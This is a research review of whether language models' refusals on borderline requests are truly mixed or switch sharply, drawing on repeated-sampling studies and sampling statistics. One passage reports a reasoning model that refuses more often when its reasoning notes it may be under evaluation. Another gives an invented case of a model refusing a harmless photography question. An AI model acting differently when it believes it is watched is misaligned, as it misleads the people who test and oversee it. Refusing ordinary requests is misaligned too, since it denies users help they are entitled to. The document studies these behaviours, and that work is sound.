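# Language-model refusals near the boundary: real ambiguity or a sharp switch between complying and refusing

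## Compliance rates and three explanations of borderline behaviour

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse requests that could cause serious harm and to help with the rest. For most requests, the outcome is easy to predict. A model will provide a soup recipe, for example, but not instructions for making a bomb. Borderline requests are less predictable. If a user sends the same one a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, the model may comply every time, refuse every time, or comply only some of the time.

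Larsen (2026) and Gondil (2026) reached quite different conclusions about how often models split in this way, but their results conflict less than they seem to because they counted different things. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, twenty times each, and found that the verdict on the response changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that behaviour "is rarely truly ambiguous" and clusters at almost always complying or almost always refusing.

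### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software that runs the model then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), adds it to the text and repeats the process. The random draws come from a random-number generator, and changing its starting value, called the seed, produces different draws.

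Temperature controls how much randomness enters each choice of token. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature shrinks the differences between tokens and a low one enlarges them. Suppose a response can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and at temperature 1 their probabilities are 90% and 10%, which makes the odds 9 to 1. At temperature T, the odds become 9 to the power 1/T. At temperature 2 they fall to 3 to 1, which gives "Sure" a 25% chance, and at 0.5 they rise to 81 to 1, which gives it about 1%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the likelier token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

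The opening of a response matters a good deal for refusals, since the first few tokens usually show whether a model is refusing. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled them again at a very high temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the new responses were still coherent refusals. The other 8% or so included gibberish as well as compliance.

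Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, but in practice it does not. Thinking Machines' engineering post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load. A server processes users' requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order gives a slightly different sum. In Larsen's greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of the differences are harmless changes in wording. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this numerical noise hardly moves token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it should matter most for prompts on which the model is already split between complying and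 refusing.

### True and observed rates

The true compliance rate, p, is the probability that a response complies when the model, exact prompt, temperature and every other setting are fixed. Researchers can only estimate p by collecting n responses, counting the k that comply, and reporting the observed compliance rate, k/n, which may differ noticeably from p when n is small. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, similarly models each response as a toss of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. Broadwater adds that treating the tosses as independent is an approximation, because responses from one service may share server conditions.

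A mid-range rate is a true compliance rate between 20% and 80%. A mixed prompt is one that drew at least one refusal and at least one compliance in the samples taken. The two are easy to confuse, but a prompt can be mixed without having a mid-range rate. If its true compliance rate is 5%, for example, twenty samples have a 64% chance of including at least one compliance.

To count compliances, a judge must label each response. The judge can be a person but is far more often a second model. Howard and colleagues used the majority verdict of three judge models. Larsen's judges labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance (hedged or limited help) or compliance. With partial answers, a prompt's compliance rate depends on whether they are counted as compliance or refusal.

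Published figures do not always match the definition of p. Larsen's rate for a prompt comes from twenty responses spread evenly over four temperatures between 0 and 1, so it averages four different values of p. Gondil's rate comes from three wordings of each request, generally with one answer to each, so it mixes the effect of wording with the effect of chance. Three answers can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, none of which falls in the 40–60% range that Gondil found almost empty.

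### What an overall rate conceals

The overall compliance rate can't distinguish between two hypothetical models tested on a benchmark of 100 prompts. Model A has a true compliance rate of 50% on every prompt, while model B always complies with 50 of the prompts and always refuses the other 50. Both have an overall compliance rate of 50%, but a second run of the benchmark would tell them apart. If a model complies with a prompt at rate p, the chance that two responses to that prompt disagree is 2p(1 − p). This is one half for every prompt on model A and zero on model B, so about 50 of the 100 labels would change for model A and none for model B.

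Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B lie between these extremes. The judge gave the same label to all twenty responses for 68% of prompts, while the labels varied for the other 32%. The rates over all responses, 83.1% refusal, 10.9% partial compliance and 5.9% compliance, hide this variation and make the model look consistently cautious. Tests that ask each prompt only once cannot detect the variation because, as Broadwater points out, a model that refuses that time but would sometimes comply looks the same as one that would refuse every time.

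### Three explanations

Requests can be ordered by a feature that makes a model more reluctant to comply, such as how much practical detail the user wants about a risky hobby. A response curve plots the compliance rate against that feature. It starts near 100%, crosses 50% at some point, and ends near 0%. The refusal boundary is the set of all requests at which the true compliance rate crosses 50%.

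If the boundary is gradual, the compliance rate changes slowly as requests change, and mid-range rates are common near the boundary. This would explain inconsistent responses by supposing that the choice between complying and refusing stays open until the model answers. If the boundary is a sharp switch, a small change in the request moves the rate between near 0% and near 100%. The model then consistently complies or consistently refuses for nearly every prompt, and only prompts almost exactly at the boundary have mid-range rates.

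These two differ only in how steeply compliance falls from one request to the next. Suppose the log-odds of compliance, ln(p/(1 − p)), falls by a constant amount s with each step along the row of requests. The log-odds is about 1.4 when the compliance rate p is 80% and about −1.4 when it is 20%, so the rate takes about 2.8/s steps to fall from 80% to 20%. If s is 0.5, that is five or six steps, and the requests along the way have mid-range rates. If s is 10, it is roughly a quarter of a step, and most rows would contain no request with a rate between 80% and 20%. Calling a boundary "sharp" therefore means little without some idea of how far apart the requests are.

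In a hidden mixture, the mid-range compliance rate is real, but it comes from several internal paths, each of which almost always leads to compliance or almost always leads to refusal. Many models write a reasoning trace, which is working text, before they answer. If half the traces for a prompt start by assuming the user is a curious student and end in help, while the other half start from suspicion and end in refusal, then p is 50%, even though each completed trace determines whether the model complies. In general, p is the sum of wⱼpⱼ over the paths, where wⱼ is the probability that the model takes path j and pⱼ, the compliance rate on that path, is close to 0 or 1. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that fixing a single trace greatly reduced the variation in whether four open reasoning models refused.

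The hidden-mixture explanation is substantive only if the path is complete before the answer begins. If a path could be as long as the entire response, every mid-range compliance rate would trivially be a hidden mixture, because each finished response has either complied or refused.

| Explanation | (a) Spread of rates across prompts | (b) Response curve | (c) Repeated answers from one fixed reasoning trace |
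|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual boundary | Many mid-range rates near the boundary | Changes slowly over many small steps | Still a mix of compliance and refusal |
| Sharp switch | Rates pile up near 0% and 100%, with few between | Jumps within a step or two | All alike, and nearly always the same from one trace to the next |
| Hidden mixture | Mid-range rates occur | Can change slowly, as the share of complying paths changes | All alike within a trace, but different between traces |

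Only column (c) can distinguish all three explanations, and only if the researcher compares several traces for the same prompt. A gradual boundary and a hidden mixture can produce the same spread of rates and the same response curve, so researchers need fixed traces to distinguish them. Gondil describes "relatively sharp transitions" between the two clusters. That phrase describes a response curve, but the evidence is a spread of rates over 300 separate requests. The same model could also switch sharply on one topic and waver on another, so one explanation need not hold for every topic.

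### Ambiguous requests and undecided models

A request is ambiguous when informed people disagree about whether to comply, or when the written policy does not settle it. This does not depend on how any model responds. A model is undecided on a particular prompt when its compliance rate on that prompt is mid-range. Ambiguity and indecision can each occur without the other, as some invented cases show.

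A user asks for a mock obituary of a living politician. The request is ambiguous, since some editors would call it ordinary satire and others would call it cruel, but the model refuses it 100 times out of 100. Another user asks how to shoot a wedding in poor light. The model refuses 45 times out of 100, presumably because of the word "shoot". Every human reader would understand that the question is about photography, so the inconsistency comes from the model rather than the request.

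In the other two cases, the model's behaviour matches people's judgments. Teachers disagree over whether writing a teenager's personal essay for a college application is help or cheating, and when a parent asks for a finished one, the model complies 50 times out of 100. Nobody objects to a request for a lentil soup recipe, and the model provides it every time.

Not all human disagreement makes a request ambiguous. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes about the labelling task, by policy wording that leaves room for interpretation, and by real differences in values. A mistaken label is not evidence that the request is ambiguous. But a rule against "offensive language", to use the paper's example, leaves open whether a teacher may quote such language, and more careful labelling can't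 settle that question.

Developers' policies contain gaps of this kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, acknowledges that models often work in areas where no single answer will satisfy everyone. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that three leading models agreed only moderately when judging whether responses complied with a written specification, and that they interpreted its principles in fundamentally different ways.

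In image classification, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a weak to moderate correlation, 0.24 to 0.55, between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement. This is only limited evidence about refusals, because classifying images differs from responding to requests. Gondil's data are more relevant. Requests that Gondil had classed in advance as "borderline" drew refusals just 0.3% of the time, compared with 57% for those classed as "likely harmful". A request can evidently look borderline to the person who writes the test but pose no difficulty for the model.

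Larsen's data suggest a closer link. Of 112 copyright-related prompts, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a prompt's 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Larsen argues that instability concentrates where the boundaries of harm are unclear. That may well be right, but Larsen did not ask people whether they disagreed about the copyright prompts, and so inferred the ambiguity from the instability it is supposed to explain.

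### What depends on the answer

Anyone who builds a safety benchmark can afford a limited number of responses and must divide them between more prompts and more repeats of each prompt. With m prompts drawn at random from a large stock and n responses to each, the variance of the estimated overall compliance rate is

Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mn).

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and the second from variation in the model's responses to the same prompt. If the whole stock resembles the prompts of model B, the second term is zero and repeating prompts doesn't reduce the standard error. If it resembles those of model A, the first term is zero and a repeat reduces the standard error as much as a new prompt does. For 100 prompts with ten responses each, the standard error is 5 percentage points in model B's case and 1.6 in model A's.

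To test how many responses are needed to classify a single prompt, Larsen took Llama 3.1 8B's majority label over all twenty responses to each prompt as the truth and checked how often smaller samples matched it. One response matched 92.5% of the time, three 95.1% and ten 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three responses per prompt when a test pools several temperatures, and ten for stricter purposes. This is sensible for prompts with a settled label. If the model is equally likely to comply or refuse, the prompt has no such label, and only the compliance rate is worth reporting.

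The answer also affects what a single refusal means. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message, and describes the model's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". If the boundary is a sharp switch, that description fits, and one refusal is good evidence of what nearly all of the 1,000 would receive. If p is 50%, about 500 of them get help, and nothing about the users determines which. A tester who reports from one conversation that the model "refuses" the request is then reporting a chance outcome. Under a hidden mixture, even the model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of a policy, because they belong to the path the model happened to take, and the next user may get full help with an equally fluent justification.

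## How often repeated sampling finds mid-range rates

When researchers send a model the same prompt many times, they mostly get the same result, either compliance or refusal. In Larsen's data, which allow the most direct count of exceptions, only about one prompt in twenty had an observed compliance rate well away from both 0% and 100%. That count comes from small models. Studies of larger models either collect few responses per prompt or report averages over many prompts, which can hide mid-range rates.

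### Twenty responses from small open models

Larsen took 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. The requests did not include the extra text that attackers add to defeat refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with five seeds at each temperature. This gave 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in all.

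Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that carry its most common label:

index = max(refusals, partial compliances, compliances) / 20

A prompt that draws 20 refusals scores 1. One that draws 10 refusals, 7 partial compliances and 3 compliances scores 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The results below use labels from a single judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

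| Model | Refusals among all responses | Prompts whose label ever changed | Prompts with an index below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 12.0% |

The last two columns don't give the share of prompts with mid-range compliance rates. The first counts a prompt even if only one response in twenty differs from the rest. The second is stricter, but it still counts a prompt whose responses split evenly between refusal and partial compliance, even though the model never fully complies.

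Larsen also rescored the responses with only two labels, which comes closer to measuring mid-range rates. With two labels, an index below 0.8 means that the more common label appears at most 15 times out of 20, so the model complied between 5 and 15 times. Averaged over the four models, 5.3% of prompts fell in that range when partial answers counted as compliance, and 4.8% when they counted as refusal. The three-way label changed at least once for 24.9% of prompts. Most of the instability in Larsen's headline figure therefore comes from prompts where the model occasionally departed from its usual answer or moved in and out of the "partial" category.

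In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 pairs of a prompt and a model (13%) had at least one full compliance in 20 tries. If partial answers count as refusals, about 400 of those pairs were mixed. In the other 55 or so, under 2% of all pairs, the model fully complied all 20 times. Around 170 of the mixed pairs had between 5 and 15 compliances, and the other 230 or so had fewer than 5 or more than 15.

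These numbers also weaken one of Larsen's arguments. Within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates had lower stability (rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70), which Larsen takes as evidence that models waver on borderline requests. But when nearly every stable prompt is a stable refusal, a prompt that gets any compliance is almost always mixed. That alone would produce a strong negative correlation, whether or not the requests themselves were borderline.

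### The effect of temperature

Larsen's 20 responses span four temperatures, so some of the variation could come from the change in temperature. Larsen therefore examined the five responses from each temperature separately. On average across the models, the label changed within those five for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Llama's rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%, while Qwen 3 8B's rose from 12.0% to 17.6% by temperature 0.3 and then to only 18.4% at temperature 1.0.

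The mean stability index fell much less, from 0.977 to 0.942, because most prompts kept one label at every temperature. Raising the temperature mainly affects a minority of prompts close enough to the boundary for their label to change.

The changes at temperature 0 come from numerical differences between runs and partly from a judge that labelled identical texts differently. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on plain and encoded versions of prompts, found a similar but smaller effect. Verdicts flipped between repeated greedy runs in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

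A model's average failure rate can stay about the same while its responses to individual prompts become less predictable. Broadwater tested four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 and found that the average failure rate hardly changed for three of them. One of the three was Qwen 2.5 7B, for which Larsen found that the share of prompts whose label changed rose from 9.2% at temperature 0 to 20.1% at 0.7. The two studies used different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable, but both results can be true. Extra randomness can make a model occasionally comply with prompts it used to refuse and occasionally refuse prompts it used to comply with, and these changes can cancel out in the average.

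The share of prompts with mid-range refusal rates depends on the sampling temperature. Larsen's figure of about 5% pools results from all four temperatures, so it could include prompts that the model always refused at low temperatures and usually complied with at high ones.

### Four more responses from production models

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) searched for prompts that commercial models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer, in order to test a persuasion technique on those models. The search produced one of the larger records of repeated refusals from current production models.

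Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and sorted them by the suites' own labels into benign (5,914), controversial (1,149) and harmful (601). Six models answered every prompt once, at the provider's default sampling settings. Two judge models from other companies labelled each response, and a response counted as a refusal only if both judges labelled it one. Jordan then re-ran each benign or controversial prompt four more times on every model that had refused it.

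A prompt counted as mixed if those four new responses included at least one refusal and at least one non-refusal. A response counted only if the two judges agreed on it, and at least three of the four had to count.

| Model | Refused at first | Asked again | Enough agreed labels | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 790 | 354 | 297 | 30 (10.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,990 | 1,403 | 1,311 | 144 (11.0%) |
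| GPT-5.6 sol | 1,029 | 568 | 462 | 9 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,599 | 1,025 | 833 | 75 (9.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,344 | 774 | 702 | 105 (15.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 928 | 394 | 336 | 37 (11.0%) |

Across the six models, 400 of 3,941 cases, or about 10%, were mixed. For these prompts, it is broadly true that a refusal from a production model usually stands when the user asks again. However, the screening left out several groups, and the 10% can't be applied to them.

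The largest omission is every prompt that a model answered the first time. Jordan asked again in 4,518 of 45,984 cases, so the other 41,466 have one response each. This biases the repeated sample towards prompts that models usually refuse. A prompt with true compliance rate p is asked again only if the model refuses it at first, which happens with probability 1 − p (ignoring partial answers). That probability is 80% when p is 20% but only 20% when p is 80%, although both rates are equally mid-range. The 400 mixed cases are under 1% of all 45,984, but that figure treats every prompt with a single response as stable.

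The harmful prompts are also missing from the second pass. This complicates any comparison with Larsen, whose prompts were all harmful and came partly from the same HarmBench collection. Larsen measured how small models respond to harmful requests, while Jordan measured how production models respond to mostly harmless requests that they had refused once. A difference between their percentages could come from the models or the prompts, and the two studies provide no way to separate these effects.

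Some providers run a separate classifier that stops a request before or during the response. It stopped Opus 5 on 794 of the 7,664 prompts, compared with 790 on which the model itself wrote a refusal. Jordan logged these blocks separately and did not retry them. A block and a written refusal have much the same effect on a user, so the compliance rate that users experience depends on both.

The definition of "mixed" also leaves out some inconsistent cases. If a model refused a prompt at first and then complied in all four new responses, the prompt didn't count as mixed, because Jordan considered only the new responses. Jordan had a good statistical reason to exclude the first response, having used it to select the prompts, but such a prompt is plainly mixed over all five responses.

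The percentages also depend on how Jordan handled responses on which the judges disagreed. The most permissive rule counted a response as a refusal only if both judges called it one, and counted everything else as an answer. Under that rule, the mixed share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%, depending on the model. Jordan therefore treats the shares as order-of-magnitude figures and advises against ranking the models by them.

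The low figure for GPT-5.6 sol calls for particular caution. In Jordan's main experiment, 23.3% of pairs of its responses to the same conversation setup were identical character for character, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and under 0.7% for every other model. Its default settings may allow less randomness, which would make its answers repeat more often even if its refusal boundary were no sharper than other models'.

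A small follow-up suggests that the screening did pick out prompts that the model handles less consistently. Jordan reran 150 prompts that Haiku 4.5 had previously refused, ten times each. The model complied with the previously mixed prompts 16.4% or 27.6% of the time on average, depending on the kind of request, compared with 5.6% or 2.3% for the others. On average, it still refused the mixed prompts most of the time.

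### Deeper sampling, mostly reported as averages

Broadwater took far more responses per prompt. He sent 90 prompts about safety and security to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A response counted as a failure if it was unsafe or incoherent. At temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 7.8%, although most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish and had nothing to do with compliance.

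A hundred responses would be enough to estimate each prompt's rate quite well, but these figures are averages over all 90 prompts. Like the overall rates of the hypothetical models A and B, they don't show how the failures are spread across prompts. Broadwater also shows that fewer prompts had a perfect record after repeated sampling than after three responses. We should expect this if some prompts fail occasionally, even if none has a mid-range rate.

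Broadwater's further conclusion, that testing with few responses per prompt had concealed Gemma's much higher failure rate, is less well supported. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 in a standard test with three responses per prompt. Its results over 100 responses correspond to about 0.88 on Broadwater's scoring scale, which gives half marks for failing to refuse clearly. But an average over three responses per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100, and the prompts and temperature were the same, so the extra responses can't easily explain the gap. Some other difference between the two runs, perhaps in the grading, probably contributed.

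An average refusal rate much closer to 50% appears in Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They studied Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and collected 500 responses per prompt. On the 52 prompts they used for their main experiment, the model refused 46.3% of the time overall. If they looked only at responses in which the model's reasoning didn't mention that it might be under test, the average refusal rate per prompt was 40.1%, with a median of 33.0%. (The experiment itself used 50 continuations per prompt, but these started from reasoning that the researchers had cut off and edited, so they aren't repeats of the original prompt.)

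An average near 50% could come entirely from prompts near 0% and prompts near 100%. The median of 33% rules this out, because a list containing only values near 0% and 100% could not have that median. It doesn't show how many prompts lie in between.

Zhuang and Aranguri's counts for one prompt add up to 336 compliances and 164 refusals. The observed compliance rate is 67%, and with 500 responses the uncertainty is about 4 percentage points either way. A mid-range rate can therefore be real and precisely measured, at least with this judge. But they used this prompt to illustrate several kinds of reasoning that each led sometimes to compliance and sometimes to refusal, so its results had to be mixed and it may not be typical.

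The way the prompts were selected also makes them a poor guide to how common mid-range rates are among requests in general. They come from FORTRESS, a collection of requests about national security and public safety, and the researchers used only its adversarial half, which is worded to get harmful requests past a model. From these they kept the 55 prompts that most often led the model to remark in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and later dropped three. The model refused 63.3% of the time when it made such a remark and 36.3% when it didn't. Prompts chosen because they provoke this kind of reasoning could easily be ones on which the model is unusually inconsistent.

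In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models with broader coverage but fewer repeats, putting 542 biology prompts to 52 models ten times each. Experts wrote 398 of the prompts as requests that models should refuse for general users, and 144 as requests that models should answer. Average refusal rates on the prompts that models should refuse ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

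An average compliance rate near 0% or 100% limits how many prompts can have mid-range rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 3.6% of responses to the first group, so at most 18% of those prompts could have had observed compliance rates of 20% or higher. A larger share would by itself push the average above 3.6%. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for GPT-5.5, which refused 67.2% of the time in its first run.

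Marshall and colleagues also classify individual prompts, counting a model as refusing a prompt if it did so at least seven times in ten. By this standard, all 52 models refused only 10 of the 398 prompts, and the number fell to 4 when the standard was ten refusals out of ten. For each of the other six prompts, then, at least one model answered at least once, but the counts don't show how often. The seven-in-ten rule also groups a prompt that a model refused six times with one it never refused.

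For anyone planning to sample repeatedly, their most useful result is that refusal rates can change within weeks. They retested four models on 2 July 2026, some weeks after the first run, with identical prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the first group rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. Gemini's refusals had also shifted almost entirely from text written by the model to blocks by the provider's system.

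Repeated samples of a commercial model measure the same system only if the provider changes nothing while they are being collected. If a model always answers a prompt in May and always refuses it in July, a researcher who collects five responses in each month will record a compliance rate of 50%, even though the true rate was never close to that.

### Where mixed responses cluster

In Larsen's data, instability is concentrated in copyright-related prompts, 89.3% of which were unstable. The 112 prompts in this group had an average stability index of 0.568 and an average compliance rate of 45.9%. The next highest shares of unstable prompts were for hacking (22% of 118) and misinformation (20% of 30). The 15 prompts about self-harm were highly stable, with an average index of 0.990. Prompts with an index between 0.4 and 0.6 made up 7.9% of the total and were mostly about copyright.

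The exact figures are unreliable. Larsen assigned the subjects afterwards by searching the prompts for keywords, and does not specify which model or judge the breakdown by subject refers to. The percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable prompts in total. But Larsen's totals for individual models are between 59 and 105 with one judge, and about 125 for Llama with the other, so the breakdown can't come from any of these sets of results as reported. The gap between copyright and the other subjects is so wide that it would probably remain after a correction, but the 89.3% figure is too uncertain to quote as a precise rate.

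It is also unclear how much of the cluster reflects indecision about whether to help. In one of Larsen's copyright examples, the model refused twice, partly complied 11 times and fully complied 7 times. If a model agrees to recite a protected text but produces only a fragment, the judge could label the response a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

If the cluster is real, the overall share of unstable prompts depends strongly on what the benchmark contains. Copyright prompts are 13% of Larsen's set. If 100 of them were unstable, they would make up 11.4% of all 876 prompts, about the same as the total unstable share for either Qwen model and more than the total for Llama or Gemma. A benchmark without copyright questions could make the same models look much more consistent.

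There is less evidence of such clusters in larger models. Jordan classified requests by whether a full answer would provide something usable, such as instructions or a template, or only an opinion or explanation. About 81% of the mixed cases were clearly of the first kind, but so were about 84% of all the refused prompts that Jordan classified, so this distinction barely helps identify mixed cases. Subject may matter more, but roughly 70% to 80% of the prompts that Jordan asked again came from two suites of harmless requests that look dangerous, FalseReject and OR-Bench-Hard. Those repeated prompts included no comparable test of copyright, the subject on which Larsen's small models varied most.

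Marshall and colleagues did find a strong effect of subject in frontier models, but of a different kind. A single theme, which they keep anonymous for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, so the typical model was consistent rather than undecided, even though the experts thought it should refuse these requests.

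## What a handful of samples says about one prompt

If a model is equally likely to comply with a prompt or refuse it, five responses will all agree about one time in sixteen. A small sample can therefore make an evenly split prompt look consistent, or a nearly consistent one look evenly split. Most of the prompt-level results above come from three to twenty responses per prompt, so both errors are possible.

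### The error in an observed rate

Score each response 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. A single response then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If responses are independent, their variances add, so the number of compliances k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing k by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², and the standard error of the observed compliance rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

When p is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points for five responses, 11 for twenty and 5 for a hundred. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same formula to an AI agent's repeated attempts at one task. They note that tasks with the same p can still have different observed rates.

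If a model complies with a prompt with probability p, all n responses agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For five responses, that is 6.25% when p is 50% and about 33% when p is 20%, so about a third of prompts at the lower edge of the mid-range would look settled. Chance can also move a prompt into the mid-range. A prompt with a true compliance rate of 10% has a 41% chance of drawing at least one compliance in five, which is enough for an observed rate of 20%.

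Chance can make mid-range rates look more or less common than they are, depending on how many prompts have each true rate. Suppose 950 prompts have a true rate of 2% and 50 have a true rate of 50%. With five responses per prompt, about 91 of the 950 and 47 of the 50 would get both refusals and compliant responses. About two-thirds of these mixed prompts would therefore have a true rate of 2%, far from the mid-range.

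Twenty responses give a much better estimate. A prompt with a true compliance rate of 50% lands in Larsen's unstable band of 5 to 15 compliances 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% lands there only 4% of the time. But a prompt with a true rate of 20% lands there just 37% of the time, so Larsen's figure of about 5% probably misses some prompts near the edge of the mid-range.

### Intervals and sample sizes

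The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows why this is a poor choice for small samples. If a model refuses 20 times out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the result were certain. In the paper's simulations, these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 data points.

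They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes. The Wilson interval keeps every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, calculating the standard error from that value of p rather than from the observed rate. With r = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

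[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Compliances | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

A model that refuses a prompt five times in a row could still have a true compliance rate of 43% on that prompt. It takes 16 refusals in a row to bring the upper limit on that rate below 20% and rule out a mid-range rate. Ten compliances in twenty samples establish that the rate is mid-range, but not whether the model usually complies or usually refuses.

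A researcher may only want to know which of two compliance rates a prompt has. The simplest rule is to set a cutoff and choose the higher rate if the model complies at least that many times. The table gives the smallest number of responses for which some cutoff keeps the probability of a wrong choice below a chosen limit, whichever rate is correct.

| True rates to tell apart | Each mistake at most 5% | Each mistake at most 1% |
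|---|---|---|
| 50% and 2% | 8 responses (cutoff 2) | 14 responses (cutoff 3) |
| 50% and 10% | 13 responses (cutoff 4) | 25 responses (cutoff 7) |
| 20% and 10% | about 135 responses | about 270 responses |

A fairly small number of samples can distinguish a prompt the model refuses about half the time from one it almost always refuses. Deciding whether a prompt falls just inside or just outside the mid-range takes many more, and few studies of refusals collect enough samples per prompt to do it.

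### Why flip rates depend on the number of samples

Many studies report the share of prompts whose label ever changed from one response to another. A prompt is counted as soon as one response's label differs from the rest, and every extra response makes that more likely.

| True compliance rate | Mixed in 4 responses | Mixed in 5 | Mixed in 20 | Mixed in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
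| 5% | 19% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Unless p is exactly 0 or 1, a prompt will eventually flip if it is sampled enough times. The flip rate therefore depends on n, the number of samples per prompt, as well as on the model, so rates from studies with different n are not comparable.

In Larsen's data, the label changed for 14.5% of prompts when the five responses at each temperature were counted separately, averaged over temperatures and models. It changed for 24.9% when the same responses, with the same labels, were counted in sets of twenty. Some of the increase comes from real differences between temperatures, which only the pooled count includes. Jordan used only four new responses per prompt to look for mixed prompts, so a prompt with a true rate of 5% had at most a 19% chance of counting as mixed, compared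 with 64% in a set of twenty. Jordan's 10% and Larsen's 25% would probably have differed even if both had tested the same models on the same prompts.

A better statistic for comparing studies is the chance that two of a prompt's responses, picked at random, disagree:

2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)).

The share of response pairs that disagree has an expected value of 2p(1 − p) for any sample of two or more responses, where p is the probability that the model complies. Collecting more responses therefore makes this statistic more precise without raising its expected value. The share is 0.4 when one response in five complies and 0.1 when one in twenty does, whereas a flip rate counts both prompts the same.

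### How well one response predicts the majority

Larsen checked how often small samples from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the full set of responses. The full set had twenty responses when all four temperatures were pooled and five at any single temperature.

| Responses drawn | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
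| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 10 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 97.8% |

A prompt's stability index is, by definition, the chance that one response drawn from its set of twenty has the most common label. The 92.5% for a single pooled response is therefore the average stability index for this model and judge, which makes it less independent than it appears.

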